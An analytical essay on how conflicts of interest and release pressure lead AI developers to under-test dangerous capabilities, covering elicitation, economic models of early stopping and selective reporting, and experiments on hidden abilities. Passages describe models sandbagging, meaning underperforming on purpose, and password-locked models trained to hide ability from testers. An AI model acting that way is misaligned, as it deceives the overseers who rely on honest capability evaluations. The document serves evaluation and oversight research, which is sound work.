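# Conflicts of interest and release pressure as causes of weak capability testing by AI developers

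## How a developer's own test becomes a claim that a model is safe to release

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something, or help a person do something, that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. Companies that build the most capable models run these tests on their own models before release. Several have published a safety framework, a policy that describes the company's tests and sets capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which it requires stronger safeguards, delay or restricted release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools of 2021 did. OpenAI has committed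 not to deploy such a model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk.

A score below the threshold lets a developer release a model sooner and with fewer safeguards, and the same developer chooses how hard to test. This raises the suspicion that developers may stop work on a test early, or run it with a weak setup, because a low score suits them or a launch date is close. The published result would then understate what other people could later get from the model. The suspicion is hard to check, and judging it takes some knowledge of how the tests work, because a test can also produce a low score for reasons unrelated to anyone's interests.

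### Why a score is a lower bound

A model's score depends heavily on elicitation, the work of getting the model to show its full ability on a task through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an example from computer security in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws in a benchmark covering a common class of software flaw. Another team then built better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it run code, read the output and try again. The same model then exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt and all of them when given several.

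The first result was a case of under-elicitation, which is testing that leaves a model's measured ability below what a capable and motivated user could reach. A failed task is weaker evidence than a completed one, because the model may lack the ability or may only need a better prompt, more attempts or a few days of training. OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation in its own tests as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in use. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic work on model capabilities, more bluntly calls a claim about what a model can do "just a claim about a testing configuration" if it comes without an account of the elicitation.

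To justify releasing a model because of a low score, a developer also needs to support an upper-bound claim, which is that downstream users will not get more dangerous capability from the model than the developer's own tests did. OpenAI tried to support such a claim in its 2025 study of gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out the argument this requires. The developer has a red team, a group that plays the attacker, stand in for the people it is worried about, and shows that the team is at least as capable as they are. In Redwood's example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone-wolf terrorists who might try to misuse the model, and each contractor is probably more skilled. If the team gets nothing dangerous out of the model, the terrorists are unlikely to either.

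Barnett and Thiergart think that testers could meet this condition in principle but that current evaluations don't. Testers can have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, or the freedom to fine-tune it. But a state's specialists may still outdo them, and once the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are public or stolen, attackers have much the same advantages as the testers. The disagreement with Redwood Research is narrower than it looks, because Redwood's bound covers a specified adversary at a fixed moment, and Redwood concedes that a developer probably cannot find a stand-in for the whole machine-learning research community as its methods improve. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can at least rerun the tests as methods advance, but it loses that control if it publishes them, which is why *Restricting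 the Model, Missing the System* (2026) calls for elicitation testing of such models before release.

### The steps from a model to a decision

The developer first chooses which version of the model to test. Training produces a series of saved versions, called checkpoints. The one meant for customers has usually learned to refuse dangerous requests, so testing it may measure refusals more than ability. OpenAI commits to testing a version that rarely refuses, but it decides which checkpoint to examine during development. Its own Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, decides whether OpenAI's safety framework covers a model when this is unclear.

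The developer then sets up the test by choosing the tasks, the tools and the number of attempts. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists an intention to avoid underestimating the model among the features these policies share. OpenAI promises to use the highest-capability settings and the best scaffolds available. Such promises leave many details unspecified. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 50% on this point because the company listed prompting, fine-tuning and tools without showing that they would match the efforts of a real attacker. Testing can also fall short in practice. According to *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, Anthropic once acknowledged that some of its evaluations "lacked some basic elicitation techniques", such as having the model reason in writing before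 it answers.

The developer also sets the budget for testing. METR (2024) wanted a procedure that developers could afford, so it designed its example protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and around a month. It warns that following its elicitation guidelines may still underestimate a model's capabilities. There is no reason specific to biology or hacking for testing to last a month, and a developer is free to spend less.

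Developers may use part of the budget for evaluation fine-tuning, which is extra training during testing to see how capable a model could become in one domain. In METR's protocol, testers improve the model on one set of tasks and then measure it on another, which guards against memorized answers. OpenAI adjusts its elicitation to the access that users will have, and lists fine-tuning as a measure for models whose weights it will release. One commenter on *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* objected that training on similar tasks is a key part of adequate safety testing rather than a bonus. The developer decides whether to fine-tune the model, on which examples, and for how long.

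The developer then decides when to stop testing. METR's criterion is whether another team could rapidly and predictably get a better result, but the developer makes that judgment about its own work. Scores also vary between identical runs, so a tester who keeps repeating the test until the result falls safely below the threshold will sometimes get there by luck. METR allows repetition only with a correction for early stopping.

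Comparing the score with the threshold requires judgement. METR would first adjust the score for whatever further elicitation might add, and somebody has to choose the size of that adjustment. OpenAI fixes "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, but reaches the verdict by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. The verdict may be that the model has reached, or may have reached, a capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group can also call for deeper study, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory trials. If the automated scores stayed below the indicative thresholds, it may recommend no further action. A mistakenly low score can therefore end the inquiry without the further checks that a mistakenly high score would probably get. METR also warned that developers who design new tests after a model has crossed a threshold may face "intense pressures" to build ones that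 give the desired result.

The last step is the release decision. OpenAI requires internal sign-off, meaning that a named person or group inside the company must review the tests before a model is released. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews them and makes a recommendation, the leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. These arrangements date from April 2025, and in August 2026 OpenAI said that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it moves to public release. It says that these requirements slow the company's releases and that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety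 Advisory Group, but it does not say how often this happens.

The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI bring in an outside evaluator when OpenAI judges that a release warrants it. An outside evaluator is an organisation other than the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's tests, and an embedded evaluator is one that works inside the company with access to internal models, data or staff. The public sees the system card, which the developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a 2025 review of what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published, criticised the companies for usually not explaining why their results indicated safety. It also argued that they were under-eliciting their models' capabilities, and that outsiders had too little information to tell how badly.

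### Reasons for a low score

The simplest reason for a low score is that the model lacks the ability, in which case a longer test would have made no difference. Or the testers may have worked in good faith with the methods they knew, but missed a bug in the test or a better method that somebody found later. The jump from 5% to 71% could well have come from fixing such a bug or using a better method.

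A conflict of interest exists when whoever runs or judges a test gains from a particular result. It need not involve fraud. A team may feel little need to ask whether another week of testing would change a result it likes, but it will look for mistakes when the result is unwelcome.

Release pressure is pressure from launch dates and rivals to finish testing sooner, whatever result the developer expects. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that developers sometimes test under significant time constraints before deployment. Haste tends to lower scores, because less elicitation generally produces lower ones, so even a developer with no preference about the result could publish an understated score. Release pressure and conflicts of interest also reinforce each other, since a positive finding does the developer more harm when the launch is a week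 away. They need different remedies, though, because a guaranteed testing period would relieve release pressure but leave the conflict of interest unchanged.

Finally, the model itself may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues formally that tests of behaviour give no upper bound on a model's capability unless the model cooperates, since a model hiding an ability can behave exactly like one that lacks it. An essay from Redwood Research describes some ways round this. Fine-tuning may remove sandbagging if the model also underperforms on the training tasks, because training can then correct it. Testers would also have reason to suspect sandbagging if a model fell below the trend set by its predecessors, or failed easy problems while solving hard ones. The essay's author did not think models at the time were capable of targeted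 sandbagging, but a later Redwood assessment treats it as plausible. That assessment also says existing tests of covert capabilities plausibly fail to draw out everything a model can do, so a single low score may have more than one of these causes.

### An invented example of early stopping

The numbers here are invented. Suppose that after t weeks of evaluation fine-tuning a model's score on some dangerous task is

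S(t) = 60 − 30·exp(−t/3)

and that the capability threshold is 50. The score starts at 30 and climbs towards 60, quickly at first and then more slowly. It is 38.5 after one week, 44.6 after two, 49.0 after three and 52.1 after four. A developer that stops at two weeks reports about 45 and a verdict of "below threshold". The score reaches 50 when 30·exp(−t/3) has shrunk to 10, that is at t = 3·ln 3, or about 3.3 weeks. Some nine more days of training would have reversed the verdict.

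This developer had some warning, because at two weeks the score was still rising by about 5 points a week and was 5.4 points below the threshold. Adding a six-point margin for later elicitation, as METR's adjustment step would permit, would have put the model above the threshold.

A second invented model has a score that follows 47 − 17·exp(−t). It too starts at 30 and reaches about 45 after two weeks, but it never passes 47, however long the training lasts, so stopping at two weeks does no harm. The two models have practically the same score at that point and differ only in how they reached it. The first gained 6.1 points in its second week, while the second gained 4.0 and was slowing fast.

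The whole curve would show that the first developer stopped too soon, but not why. The best evidence of motive would be a record of the decision, such as a written plan for four weeks of training that the team dropped after seeing the score of 45, with messages that mention the threshold. Messages that mention only the launch date would point to release pressure. A two-week limit set before anyone had seen a score would still be some evidence of motive, though weaker, because a developer might choose a short limit to avoid a bad result it expects from a long run.

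Without such records, the evidence has to come from comparing many tests. Release pressure should shorten tests whether the scores are high or low. A conflict of interest should make the effort depend on the result. Testing would end soon after a reassuringly low score, final scores would cluster just under thresholds, and only scores that came out too high would be re-examined at length. If the same company tuned its models for longer and allowed more attempts on the benchmarks it advertises, lack of skill could not explain the weak safety test, although a larger budget for the commercial work might.

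If difficulty explains the developer's low score, equally equipped outsiders should get stuck at about the same level. If an outside team scores above 50 using only the methods and data the developer had at the time, difficulty is a poor explanation, but haste and motive both remain possible. If the team needed a technique that nobody had invented when the developer ran its test, the low score looks like the result of an honest effort.

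Outsiders can rarely make these comparisons from what developers publish. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out conflicts of interest and the evaluators' level of access. A system card that gave only the final score of 45 could describe either invented model.

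## What economic theory predicts when the tester gains from a low score

AI companies may gain from weak safety tests, as *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) also points out, but they have reasons to want accurate results too. Economic models help to show when the incentive to test weakly would outweigh those reasons, and whether an audience that knows about the incentive could correct for it. Economists developed most of these models to describe drug companies, committees or academic researchers, so applying them to AI takes some care.

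### A stopping rule

Suppose a developer has tested a model for some weeks, has found nothing alarming, and must decide whether to test for another week. The week costs d in delay. With probability p it reveals that the model has crossed a capability threshold, in which case the developer pays C in safeguards and lost sales. If the developer misses the crossing, the model causes harm H, of which the developer bears a share λ through lawsuits, say, or a damaged reputation. A discovery therefore saves the developer λH and costs it C, and it continues testing if

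p(λH − C) > d.

Society bears the whole of H, so it would want the developer to continue if

p(H − C) > d.

In an invented example, p = 0.2, H = 100, λ = 0.2, C = 30 and d = 5. The developer's expected gain from the week is 0.2 × (20 − 30) = −2, so it stops testing. Society's expected gain is 0.2 × (100 − 30) = 14, well above the 5 that the week costs, so continuing would be better for society.

Because the developer's figure is negative, it would stop testing even if the extra week were free, so faster tests or a later launch date would make no difference. With these numbers, the developer continues testing only if it bears more than 55% of the harm. Its share of the harm from a real catastrophe is probably much lower, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth.

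Now set C = 0, so that the developer loses nothing from a positive finding. Its gain from the week of testing rises to 0.2 × 20 = 4, which is still less than the 5 it loses from the delay, so it stops testing. This is release pressure without any conflict of interest. Here, reducing the loss from delay does help, because the developer would continue testing if that loss were 3 instead of 5.

The rule looks only one week ahead, whereas a real developer might plan a month of testing in which only the last week is likely to reveal anything. It assumes that a discovery prevents all the harm and that the developer cannot hide the discovery. It also counts the developer's costs as society's costs, although some of the lost sales go to a rival, so the true gap between the two is larger. The rule also leaves out some factors in the developer's favour. Its staff may care about harm the company would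 never pay for, and a reputation for dangerously capable models may have some publicity value, which would lower C.

Perhaps the most important omission is that the developer itself has to estimate p. A team that would rather find nothing may persuade itself that p is 5% instead of 20%. Society's gain from the week then appears to be 0.05 × 70 = 3.5, so stopping looks right even by society's standard.

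### Choosing not to know

The stopping rule assumes that the developer decides alone, but the developer may also need to satisfy a board, a regulator or a large customer. *A Theory of Influence* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2005) analyses a situation of this kind, in which one person controls how much evidence the two of them gather and another acts on it. Both see every result at the same moment, so the first person cannot hide or falsify anything and can only decide when to stop gathering evidence.

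Suppose that a board starts out 50% confident that a model is below the threshold and will approve its release at two-thirds. The developer wants approval whatever the truth. Its best plan is to keep testing until the board's confidence reaches two-thirds and then to stop at once. If the early results are bad it carries on, since it has nothing to lose, until either the board's confidence recovers or the danger is practically certain. Brocas and Carrillo's formula for the chance that a dangerous model wins approval is

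b/(1 − b) × (1 − a)/a,

where b is the confidence the board starts with and a the confidence it requires. With b = 1/2 and a = 2/3 the chance is one half.

For example, if 50 of 100 models are dangerous, a testing programme that catches half of the dangerous ones passes 75 models, 50 safe and 25 dangerous. Two-thirds of the models that pass are safe, which is just enough for the board to approve them. A more thorough programme would pass fewer models, so the developer has no reason to run one. The board knows that a third of the models it approves are dangerous, so it has not been deceived. It would prefer more testing but does not control how much is done. Kamenica and Gentzkow obtained a closely related result in 2011 for the case where the interested party designs the test in advance instead of choosing when to stop.

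In Brocas and Carrillo's model, where testing is free, more accurate tests change the board's confidence faster but don't change the chance of approval, because the developer adjusts when it stops testing. The board also can't infer anything from the decision to stop, since the developer knows no more than the board does. *Too much information?* (2008), a news release about the published version of the research, gives the example of a drug company that must publish all its findings. If preliminary trials show no short-term side effects, the company may choose not to run follow-up trials before it releases the drug.

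The board could protect itself by raising the confidence it requires to 95%, so that only about 5% of dangerous models would get through. But it would have to commit to that threshold, because it prefers release to further delay once confidence reaches two-thirds. Brocas and Carrillo assume that the two sides cannot agree in advance on how much evidence the developer will produce. With a binding rule on the length or depth of testing, that assumption would no longer hold, and the developer would lose much of its influence.

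A credible threat to test independently also helps. Suppose the board could order its own conclusive test for a fifth of what a correct decision is worth to it. To keep the board from ordering that test, the developer would have to raise the board's confidence that the model is safe to 80%, and the share of dangerous models approved would fall from a half to a quarter. The board would never have to order the test. As the cost of the test approaches zero, the developer's influence disappears.

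Some laboratory evidence suggests that people behave this way. In *Information Gatekeepers*, Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey had two opponents pay for public evidence to sway a third person. Theory predicts that when evidence becomes more expensive for one side, that side collects less and the other collects more. Participants came close to the predictions, making mistakes about 15% of the time. AI developers rarely face an opponent with comparable access to the model, so their evidence mostly lacks the balance a second side would provide.

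### Reporting the weakest result

The analysis so far assumes that the developer publishes every result. A developer that runs several tests and chooses which to publish can distort a score much more easily, and the size of the distortion is simple to calculate.

Suppose a model's scores across different reasonable test setups average 52, with a standard deviation of 5, and the capability threshold is 50. A single setup chosen beforehand gives a score below the threshold about 34% of the time. If the developer tries five setups, at least one gives a score below the threshold about 88% of the time. A developer that always reports the lowest of the five scores will report about 46 on average, which is about six points too low, even though every score it publishes is a genuine result.

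This calculation assumes that the differences in score between setups are luck, which would make the average the fair figure to report. If some setups score higher because they elicit more of the model's ability, the highest score is closer than the average to the model's true ability, and the lowest understates it by more than six points. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) therefore uses the highest level of danger that any test detects as its estimate. That estimate can still be too low, because the paper assumes that tests can miss dangers but not raise false alarms.

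An audience that suspects a tester of hiding bad results can ask for more evidence. *Strategic Private Experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Schulte, 2014) models an interested party that runs experiments in private, pays for each one, and may hide any result it dislikes. The audience agrees only if it sees enough favourable results. This can work because unfavourable results are more common when the claim is false, so someone with a false claim tends to give up before collecting enough favourable ones.

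A party with more at stake, or whose experiments are easier to repeat, has to produce more evidence to persuade its audience, so the same results should count for less from a developer with a launch pending than from a neutral tester. If an automated test gives a falsely reassuring result for a dangerous model 30% of the time, a developer would need about 17 runs on average to get five reassuring results, which might take an afternoon. It could hardly repeat a months-long laboratory trial 17 times, so a reassuring result from such a trial is harder to get by repetition. Felgenhauer and Schulte also find that if the audience can take in only a limited number of results, a party with high enough stakes cannot persuade it at all.

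### When scepticism works

An older result in economics suggests that none of this should matter very much. In 1981 Grossman and Milgrom each showed that someone with verifiable information may be unable to gain by withholding it. If every developer has a danger score that it can prove but need not publish, those with the lowest scores will publish them, because otherwise people would assume their scores were average. The developers that remain silent are then more dangerous on average, so the least dangerous of them publish too. This continues until only the most dangerous developers are silent, and people can infer from their silence that their scores are high.

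The argument applies when readers know that a result exists, because only then can they notice that it is missing. If a company has reported results from a particular biology test for each of its last four models but leaves them out for the fifth, readers will infer that the fifth result was unfavorable.

*Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* (Henry, 2009) studies a biased researcher whose effort the audience cannot see. He has to do more research than he would if the audience could see his effort, and in equilibrium he discloses everything he finds. Felgenhauer and Schulte explain why this result depends on when the researcher decides how much research to do. Henry's researcher decides at the outset, so the audience can work out the amount from his incentives and treat any gap in the report as bad news. A researcher who decides after each result whether to run another test might stop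 after five tests or after seventeen, depending on what he finds. The audience can work out his plan but not how many tests he ran, so it cannot tell whether five clean results are all he got or a selection from more. AI testing looks much more like this sequential case, because developers can add runs, change prompts and retrain as the results come in.

Even a sceptical audience can only make the developer reveal results it already has. Brocas and Carrillo extend their model to private testing and find that, if the developer's report is verifiable, the audience's scepticism forces the developer to reveal all its results. The outcome is then the same as under public testing, and the developer in the example above still stops at two-thirds confidence. A rule requiring developers to publish every result would stop them from hiding bad ones, but they would still have a reason not to look for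 them.

Some models find that mandatory disclosure can do harm. In Henry's model, a biased party does extra research to prove its honesty, and that research can benefit society, so requiring disclosure may make things worse. He also identifies cases of withholding in which a disclosure rule becomes more attractive. Felgenhauer and Loerke (2017), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Private Experimentation*, find that private testing persuades the audience less often than public testing but gives it better information. Herresthal's *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* reaches a similar conclusion when the two sides' preferences differ enough.

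These surprising results assume an audience that discounts what it reads by exactly the right amount. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2019) reports a laboratory test of a related model, in which some participants played researchers who could select their samples and others played evaluators who decided whether to approve the research. The researchers manipulated their samples much as the theory predicted, but the evaluators departed significantly from its predictions. The theoretical results are therefore a poor basis for leaving disclosure voluntary. Readers of a system card are at a further disadvantage because they often cannot see how the developer designed the test. *Endogenous Persuasion with Costly Verification* (Felgenhauer, 2017) finds that if the audience must pay to check the design, and the tester may use any design it likes, the tester cannot persuade anyone,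 even under a rule that every result be public.

### Rivals

A developer loses more by delaying release when it has competitors. Suppose the developer with C = 0, which gains 4 from another week of testing, has a rival in the same position. Each loses 2 by waiting a week if both wait, but 8 if the other releases first. If each expects the other to wait, both keep testing, since 4 is more than 2. If each expects the other to release, both stop, since 4 is less than 8. Either outcome is possible, and an assurance from the other side may be enough to keep both testing. But if each loses 6 even when both wait, because it gives up the chance to get ahead, then each stops whatever the other does. A promise would not hold in that case, and both would keep testing only if somebody enforced a rule requiring it.

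Formal models of technology races generally predict that competitors will rush. According to Bova and colleagues, an early model of AI races by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman belongs to a group in which companies trade safety against performance and gain a large advantage from being first. Under a wide range of assumptions, companies in these models sacrifice safety to compete. How well the models describe actual developers depends on how large the advantage of being first really is, because the models simply assume that it is large.

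Bova and colleagues examine what the loss would mean for testing. They imagine a scale of danger from 0 to 10 with a threshold at 5, and calculate how likely a series of tests is to detect that models have crossed it. With a modest but consistent testing programme, the chance of missing the crossing altogether is just under 10%. It rises to about 40% if evaluators lack the resources to build tests for levels above 6, so that detection there almost ceases. In the same circumstances, a programme with four times the detection rate below that level misses the crossing about 10% of the time. The numbers are illustrative, and the model does not show that competition causes the shortfall. Bova and colleagues argue separately that it does, on the ground that companies put most of their resources into getting products out sooner. They also list motivated reasoning as a barrier, and say that developers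 on a tight deadline commonly dismiss early warnings as false positives and then spend their effort justifying the dismissal.

Sharing test results can make a race worse. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), written partly by staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, describes two ways this might happen. Results published before a release could alert competitors to a coming product, and they might hurry their own. Dangerous capabilities also tend to go with general ability, so a company that reads a rival's results may discover that it has fallen behind and cut back on safety to catch up. The paper cites work by Emery-Xu and co-authors on information in races for this second danger.

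This is in tension with the case for publishing more. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that developers tell one another when a model has passed certain high thresholds, without giving detailed scores, and wait until deployment to share more. They also suggest that industry standards or regulation could set a minimum testing period before release, and that developers should avoid promising customers or investors a firm release date. These last two measures lower d in the stopping rule, which helps the developer with C = 0 but not the one with C = 30.

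### Randomised private tests

A developer that knows the questions in advance can prepare its model for them. *Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues from Stanford and Harvard, examines how an evaluator should respond if the developer cares only about its score. In its setup, the evaluator first announces how it will choose and score tasks. The developer then chooses which model to build, and the evaluator runs the test. The evaluator wants a model that does well on everything that matters to society, but it knows only some of the relevant tasks.

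If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer concentrates on those. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed set can guarantee the best model for society if it omits any relevant tasks. They then consider an evaluator that keeps its tasks private and draws one at random. The developer's best response is to build a model that does well on average across all the tasks it thinks the evaluator might hold. The closer these beliefs are to what society cares about, the smaller the loss to society. An evaluator can thus encourage good performance even on tasks it has never thought of, if the developer thinks they might come up.

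A test becomes less secret each time it is used. A score based on one task is very noisy, but the developer learns more about what the evaluator tests when each round uses more tasks. With 400 possible tasks and four revealed each round, the paper's upper bound on the loss reaches half its maximum after 100 rounds. The evaluator can counter this by finding and filling gaps in its coverage. In simulations based on a public benchmark, revealing many tasks and updating them slowly was the worst combination, and the paper describes it as the default for many benchmarks.

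The argument so far concerns benchmarks on which the developer wants a high score, but part of it still holds when the developer wants a low one. If an outside evaluator tests how dangerous a model is, the developer may be tempted to train the model to fail the particular questions it expects. Random private questions make that less useful, and the surest way to get a low score is then to make the model less dangerous overall. Shevlane and colleagues recommend private "held out" tests for much the same reason, and compare training a model to pass an audit with the Volkswagen emissions scandal.

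But the theorem does not address under-elicitation. Truong and colleagues assume that the evaluator does the measuring and that a score is the model's actual performance on the task. A developer that tests its own model can lower the measured score without changing the model. If stopping the fine-tuning early takes ten points off the score on every task, it does the same on a randomly chosen task, so the developer need not know which task is coming. An outside evaluator that isn't allowed to fine-tune the model can also get a falsely low score.

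To deal with weak elicitation, the random element would have to be a strong re-test by someone else, with a penalty attached. Suppose that outsiders re-test a share r of released models thoroughly enough to find any crossing that the developer missed, and that the developer then pays a fine F on top of its share of the harm. It continues testing if

p(λH + rF − C) > d.

With the original numbers, rF must exceed 35. If outsiders re-test one model in four, the fine must exceed 140, which is more than the entire harm. If they re-test every model, a fine of just over 35 is enough.

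## Experiments and outside re-tests that measure how much developers miss

Fines and re-tests of the kind just described are worthwhile only if a thorough re-test would often find dangerous ability that the developer missed. That depends on how large under-elicitation usually is, which is hard to measure on a newly released model because nobody knows what the model could do under ideal testing. Some researchers have got round this problem by building models whose hidden ability they know, and others by running the same test with larger and larger budgets. Outsiders have also repeated a few of the developers' tests.

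### Models trained to hide an ability

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. A tester without the password sees only the weak answers. The researchers have the password, so they can measure the hidden ability and check how much of it each elicitation method recovers.

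In the code-writing version, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to reproduce the poor answers of a model about a seventh of its size. Other versions hid the ability to solve mathematics problems, explain mistakes in code, or answer multiple-choice questions. Greenblatt and colleagues then fine-tuned the locked models on examples of good answers, without using the password. On tasks with long written answers, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives a model much less to learn from. Training on one type of problem also unlocked other types, and sometimes abilities locked with a different password.

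The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from a weak model, the locked model outperformed that model but fell short of its own hidden ability, however many examples it saw. On the task of explaining mistakes in code, it fell short even with good examples. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to recognise and reward good answers but doesn't need good examples. This recovered most of the hidden ability as long as the model's first attempts weren't too poor.

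*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) used a different training method to make the hidden ability harder to recover. Better prompts still recovered it on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it on a code-writing task.

These results weaken the excuse that fine-tuning models for evaluations costs too much. A handful of good examples may bring out an ability that a model already has but doesn't show. But if a model knows more about a dangerous task than any available expert, nobody can write those examples, and Greenblatt and colleagues expect fine-tuning to be less reliable in that case.

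The experiments also leave out much of what a real attacker might do, such as adding tools and scaffolding or using long training runs to teach a model something new. Such training is closer to what OpenAI attempted with gpt-oss. The researchers also put the hidden abilities in the models on purpose, partly because they knew of few natural examples to study. The experiments are therefore useful for learning which methods work, but they are a poor measure of how much developers miss in practice.

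### What a larger budget adds

More often, a model scores low because it ran out of time. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by letting up to 12 models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, work far longer than usual on seven benchmarks. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They measured the budget in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A model could replace its earlier work with a summary when it ran short of working memory, and it could submit another answer after thinking again.

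For five of the benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at the budget that testers typically use with the score at a much larger one:

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
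| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains vary greatly, and the usual budget explains only part of the difference. HealthBench has the smallest usual budget, yet its scores barely rose with a budget 600 times as large. The figure for FrontierMath is rough because it is based on 12 problems and varied widely between models.

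The other two benchmarks test hacking, so they are closer to a dangerous-capability evaluation. One is a set of 71 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden string of text. All ten models that attempted it were still improving at 50 million tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues count it among the clearest cases in which even their budget was too small. But their criterion for "still improving" is lenient. A model meets it if its score is rising by at least one percentage point for every tenfold increase in budget, which comes to 0.3 points over the last doubling. With five runs at each of 71 challenges, two extra successes in 355 runs would be enough. The finding is good evidence that scores had not stopped rising, but it doesn't establish that they could rise much further.

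The last benchmark is a single long attack on a simulated network, divided into 32 steps. Three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest model had levelled off, probably because the later steps were too hard for it. The newest had also levelled off, having already completed most of the steps.

Newer models generally made better use of a large budget, solving harder problems and doing so more consistently. A developer that gives every new model the same budget may therefore miss more each time, even if its skill and motives stay the same. This cause of growing under-elicitation is fairly innocent and easy to correct.

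Part of the gain in this study came from telling the model whether its answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points with this feedback and 9 points without it. Such feedback is realistic in a test of hacking, because a hacker usually finds out at once whether a break-in has worked. It is less realistic for a novice growing a virus, who may not find out for weeks and may never learn which step went wrong. McFadyen and colleagues also gave credit for the best answer a model submitted. When they counted its first or last answer instead, scores fell on most benchmarks.

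Other work suggests that a model that runs out of tokens would not always do better with more. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that doubling one model's limit of 2.5 million tokens made almost no difference on Cybench, a set of public hacking challenges, even though the model had hit that limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed. The model was apparently using its tokens without making progress.

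*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports the opposite pattern on Cybench, where success rose with spending. Most models had stopped gaining after about 50 uses of their tools, but one was still solving new challenges after 800. On a defensive task, investigating security records, more expensive runs did not reliably score higher. So a tester with a single unfinished run has to extend it to find out whether more budget would help. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that testers publish the whole curve of score against budget, which would also let readers spot early stopping.

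### Developers' scores and outsiders' scores

The budget experiments use benchmark publishers' usual settings, which may be weaker or stronger than those in a developer's safety tests. Comparing a developer's published score with an outsider's is more direct. The best-known comparisons come from AI Lab Watch, a blog by Zach Stein-Perlman, and each takes some work to interpret.

One comparison between a developer's results and an outside tester's uses RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks. A score of 0 matches the solution the model starts with, and 1 matches a human expert's solution. In its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic reported an average of 0.24 on four of these tasks. According to AI Lab Watch, Anthropic got 0.21 from the model's predecessor, while METR had earlier got 0.51 from the same predecessor on the same tasks. On these figures, the 0.30 gap between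 the two testers was ten times the 0.03 gap between the two models.

Anthropic had modified the tasks, and it had already warned that its scores were "not directly comparable" to METR's because of differences in its internal infrastructure, which it hoped to reduce. AI Lab Watch assumes that weaker elicitation caused the gap. But in an earlier post, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, Stein-Perlman conceded that METR's way of reporting its results "does seem complicated" and that he had not looked into it. He also noted that Anthropic ran one of the tasks only four times, although results varied a lot between runs. The gap of 0.30 may therefore reflect an unknown mixture of weaker elicitation, different infrastructure, different scoring and luck. It is also unclear whether the higher figure would have changed Anthropic's verdict, since Anthropic gave no threshold for this test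 and 0.51 is still only about halfway to the expert's level.

A Google DeepMind example demonstrates how much scoring alone can do. AI Lab Watch reports that DeepMind first gave a model about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, counting a single attempt, and later recalculated the result to allow several attempts. The new score was about 0.72. For a test that a model either passes or fails, the arithmetic is simple. If the chance of passing is p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one pass in n attempts is

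1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has a 15% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is 73%. DeepMind's test may not have worked exactly this way, but repeated attempts can produce a rise of this size without better prompts, tools or training. A difference in counting could also explain the entire RE-Bench gap.

The fairer of DeepMind's scores depends on whether the user can tell a good attempt from a bad one. Someone who wants a program to run faster can time eight versions and keep the quickest, but an untrained person with eight plans for making a pathogen may not know which would work. AI Lab Watch argues that people doing AI research can often try several times or pick the best output, and that seems right for most of these tasks. DeepMind made the correction itself, and the correction made its model look more dangerous, which is hard to explain if DeepMind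 only wanted a low score.

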